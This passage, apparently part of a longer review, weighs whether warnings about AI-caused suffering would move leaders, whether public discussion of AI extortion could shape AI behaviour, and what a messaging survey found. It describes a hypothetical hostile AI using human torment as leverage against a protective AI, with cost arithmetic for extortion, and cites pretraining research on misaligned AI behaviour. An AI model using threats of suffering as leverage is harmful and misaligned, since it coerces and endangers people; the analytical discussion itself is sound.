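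Miller may be right that some officials would respond to religious language, and LessWrong is a poor place to test this because most of its users are not religious. But officials who believe that God alone decides who suffers after death may find a hell built by engineers harder to accept than secular officials would. The commenter's doubt about probability applies to both religious and secular listeners. As the invented numbers illustrate, a leader who thinks torment is very unlikely has no reason to change course.

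Another commenter pointed out that Roko's basilisk is in one respect an optimistic idea. If people could make binding agreements with a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, they could help bring about one that promised to respect their values. He thought such agreements probably weren't possible, which would remove both the basilisk's threat and the hope of a bargain.

### Whether notoriety is persuasion

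The basilisk shows that a story about an AI that tortures people can attract attention. But much of its fame came from Yudkowsky's angry ban and later from a pun shared by Musk and Grimes, and another warning about suffering would have neither. The basilisk also probably does not hold the public's attention better than extinction does. Far more people know *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity.

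Most respondents to the 2016 survey knew of the basilisk, but few thought Roko was right, even though they were unusually willing to consider strange claims about AI. The company heads and officials Miller wants to reach would probably be harder to convince.

Roko had already tried something close to Miller's strategy when he used the prospect of torture to argue against building an AI, and journalists turned his argument into advice to help the machine. Miller's summary of the basilisk also leaves out Roko's conclusion. A leader who knows only the popular version may decide it is wise to side with the machine, which is the opposite of what Miller wants.

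Medieval nobles' fear of hell is weak evidence that fear of AI torment would restrain company heads. The nobles had grown up believing in hell, and each could hope to escape it by his own actions. A company head who stops building AI is still at risk if a rival continues. Suppose he thinks his own AI has a 1% chance of leading to lasting torment, a rival's has a 3% chance, and the rival will build it if he stops. Stopping would triple the risk, so the more he fears the torment, the stronger his reason to race. Fear would slow the race only if the rivals could agree to stop together. Fear of hell also led some nobles to go to war, so it did not reliably restrain them.

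Miller seems to have expected his post to upset some readers, because he told them not to end their lives out of fear of suffering risks. But he based this advice on a speculative theory about parallel worlds. An explanation of how uncertain the scenarios are and a suggestion to talk to someone would help a frightened reader more. One commenter had concluded that people should destroy brains before anyone could scan and copy them. The Effective Altruism Foundation's 2019 guidelines had warned that vivid talk of suffering might lead to such rash ideas.

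### Would open discussion give an AI ideas?

Woods published *ASI Already Knows About Torture* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 December 2025. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. She was answering people who worried that discussing suffering as a means of extortion might "give an ASI ideas" or otherwise make such threats more likely. She called their concern commendable but thought the risk was small and the benefits of discussion much larger. The forum's *S-risk* index lists the post with two points and two comments.

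Woods's first argument is that extortionists have easier and better threats. If somebody told the US president that an enormous number of simulated beings would suffer unless he obeyed, he would think the speaker was crazy and ignore the threat. Woods admits that a reader of esoteric philosophy might care, but argues that anyone willing to torture simulated beings would also be willing to threaten that reader's family, career or body.

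This is convincing when both the extortionist and the victim are human. It is weaker when the victim is an AI, which has no family or career to threaten. In Miller's example, a hostile AI uses human agony as leverage against an AI that protects humanity. The more the protecting AI cares about people, the better the threat works.

Whether extortion is profitable also depends on how much it costs to carry out the threat. In Baumann's example of Alice and Bob, carrying it out costs Alice $500, and extortion is profitable only if more than a third of victims give in. If it cost her $10, about 1% would be enough. Woods is probably right that few people would give in to save simulated strangers, but if computers can produce suffering with very few resources, a few may be enough.

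Her second argument is that a superintelligence would not need humans to give it the idea of threatening torture. She compares this worry to a snail worrying about telling humans of an advanced tactic called "slime". A superintelligence will also have read the whole internet, and drug cartels, terrorists and authoritarian governments already threaten to torture people. Humans have threatened one another with eternal torment for thousands of years.

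Woods is right that nobody can keep an AI from learning that threats exist, and one more forum post adds almost nothing to what a model can already read about the basilisk. But the text a model is trained on can also affect how it tends to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AIs behave. Adding invented documents about AIs that act against their makers' intentions notably increased such behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

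So text can affect a model's behaviour even if it teaches the model no new tactic, and "it already knows" is not a complete answer. The experiment differs from the case Woods discusses, though. The models were small, and Tice and colleagues deliberately increased the amount of relevant text, whereas a few posts about suffering risks would be a tiny part of a large model's training data. The result also does not favour silence, since adding text about good behaviour helped a great deal.

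The findings also complicate Miller's claim that public discussion of suffering risks would be a weak form of alignment, because models that learn from a society that condemns cruelty would absorb its values. They support the idea that the surrounding culture can influence a model, but they give no assurance that a vivid story about an AI torturing people would have a good influence just because its author disapproved of the torture. Descriptions of AIs behaving well are more likely to have a good influence.

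Finally, Woods argued that a small, closed circle is unlikely to solve a complex problem. She thought progress on suffering risks had been neither massive nor clear, and that even if it had been, she would not want to rely on the judgement of a few researchers. She expected that involving more people who are capable and have good values would bring a greater variety of approaches.

Yudkowsky's ban gives this argument some support, because it kept LessWrong's users from working openly on how to make threats unprofitable. But by 2025 Baumann and the Center on Long-Term Risk had published analyses of extortion, and the Center and others were advertising introductory courses and fellowships on the same forum where Woods was writing. Researchers can recruit people and explain the general problem without publishing every detail of how a threat might succeed. Woods makes a strong case for discussing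 the problem but a much weaker one for publishing those details, and she does not distinguish between the two.

### The case for caution

The best reply to Woods came from a commenter under her post, who thought her arguments had merit but were not new and had plausible counterarguments. He was unsure whether more openness would do good or harm, and recommended "roughly the current level of caution", with slightly more in some respects and slightly less in others. His main objection was that publicly urging people to treat a possible hazard more casually, under an attention-grabbing title, was "likely quite unilateralist".

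He was referring to the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each publish something, it comes out if just one of them thinks it is safe, so the most optimistic person effectively decides. If each of ten people independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous text to be safe, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them would publish it. The commenter advised anyone in Woods's position to talk privately with people who were more worried, find out how widely opinions varied, and ask whether they might be the most optimistic person in the group. He suggested that she take the post down until she had done this.

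He gave two reasons for erring on the side of silence. First, it is much easier to avoid publishing a possible hazard than to undo its publication. Second, a public debate about whether something is hazardous tends to favour openness, because the people who are most worried can't explain their reasons without revealing what they want to keep quiet.

Woods answered that she had already spoken to "a bunch of people" and had heard nothing that changed her mind, and she invited counterarguments. This only partly answers the objection, because the most optimistic member of a group will also tend to find the others unconvincing. The number of people who disagreed and the strength of their disagreement matter more. But the commenter mentioned counterarguments without stating any. LessWrong's users had faced the same difficulty in 2010, when Yudkowsky asked them to trust reasons he would not disclose.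 The commenter was much more open about his uncertainty, though, and he asked Woods to remove the post instead of deleting it for her.

In 2010 Yudkowsky was worried about what human readers might learn, whereas the people Woods was answering worry about what the AI might learn. *What are information hazards?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly distinguishes knowledge that harms whoever has it from information that may "enable some agent to cause harm" to others.

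The right precautions depend on where the danger lies. If it lies in human beliefs, a post that nobody reads is harmless, and a good refutation protects people who have read it. If it lies in what an AI learns, an unread post could still do harm as training text, and convincing human readers that the threat is empty would not help. AI companies could leave such material out of the training text without anyone having to stop discussing it. Even the repaired version of Roko's argument that Yudkowsky described in 2014 concerned the first danger, since it would harm the people who understood it.

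### What a test of messages found

Researchers could test Miller's claim that suffering would move people more than extinction. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that finished eight days before his post. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, including Rowan Emslie of the Centre for Future Generations, surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wanted to know which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

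They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. They saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages. This method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

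Messages about jobs did best. Those about children also did well, and did so most consistently. Weapons of mass destruction came next. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The scores measure relative appeal, so they don't show that warnings of extinction have no effect or put people off. They are also based on three messages per theme, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a representative.

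Miller and Trippenbach et al. agree that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people, but Miller recommends warning of something worse, while Trippenbach et al. recommend a more ordinary warning. The experiment by Trippenbach et al. can't settle the disagreement, because none of its six themes was suffering on an astronomical scale. Its participants were also members of the general public, whereas Miller was writing about a small elite that he thinks the public can't influence.

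Their explanations for the failure of extinction messages give mixed predictions about warnings of suffering. If the main cause is that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, a warning about pain might not provoke the same defence. But they also argue that people don't respond to dangers unconnected to their own experience, and a future of machine-made torment is at least as remote as extinction. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI.

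Some of the detailed results are discouraging for Miller. One message in the mental-health theme, a story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the theme's results. The researchers concluded that vivid but detached stories did worse than messages about tangible risks. Children were a strong theme, and Miller also wants leaders to think of their children, but focus group participants talked about young people who had already died after using chatbots. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to the oldest respondents and to Trump voters. If officials respond like the voters who elected them, an argument about national security may reach the administration more easily than one about hell.

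No experiment published in 2026 appears to have tested a message about suffering risks, but two studies from that year have designs that could be adapted. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people's views on AI before and after they read a packet of articles, and gave one group articles about severe, large-scale dangers to society. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a book talk on existential risk on 11 March. A useful experiment would compare warnings of extinction, of suffering caused by indifference, and of deliberate punishment, and would ask people how compelling the warning was, whether they believed it, and what they thought should follow from it.

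It would also have to measure distress, which would take a much larger sample, because a survey of about a thousand people could easily miss a rare but severe reaction.
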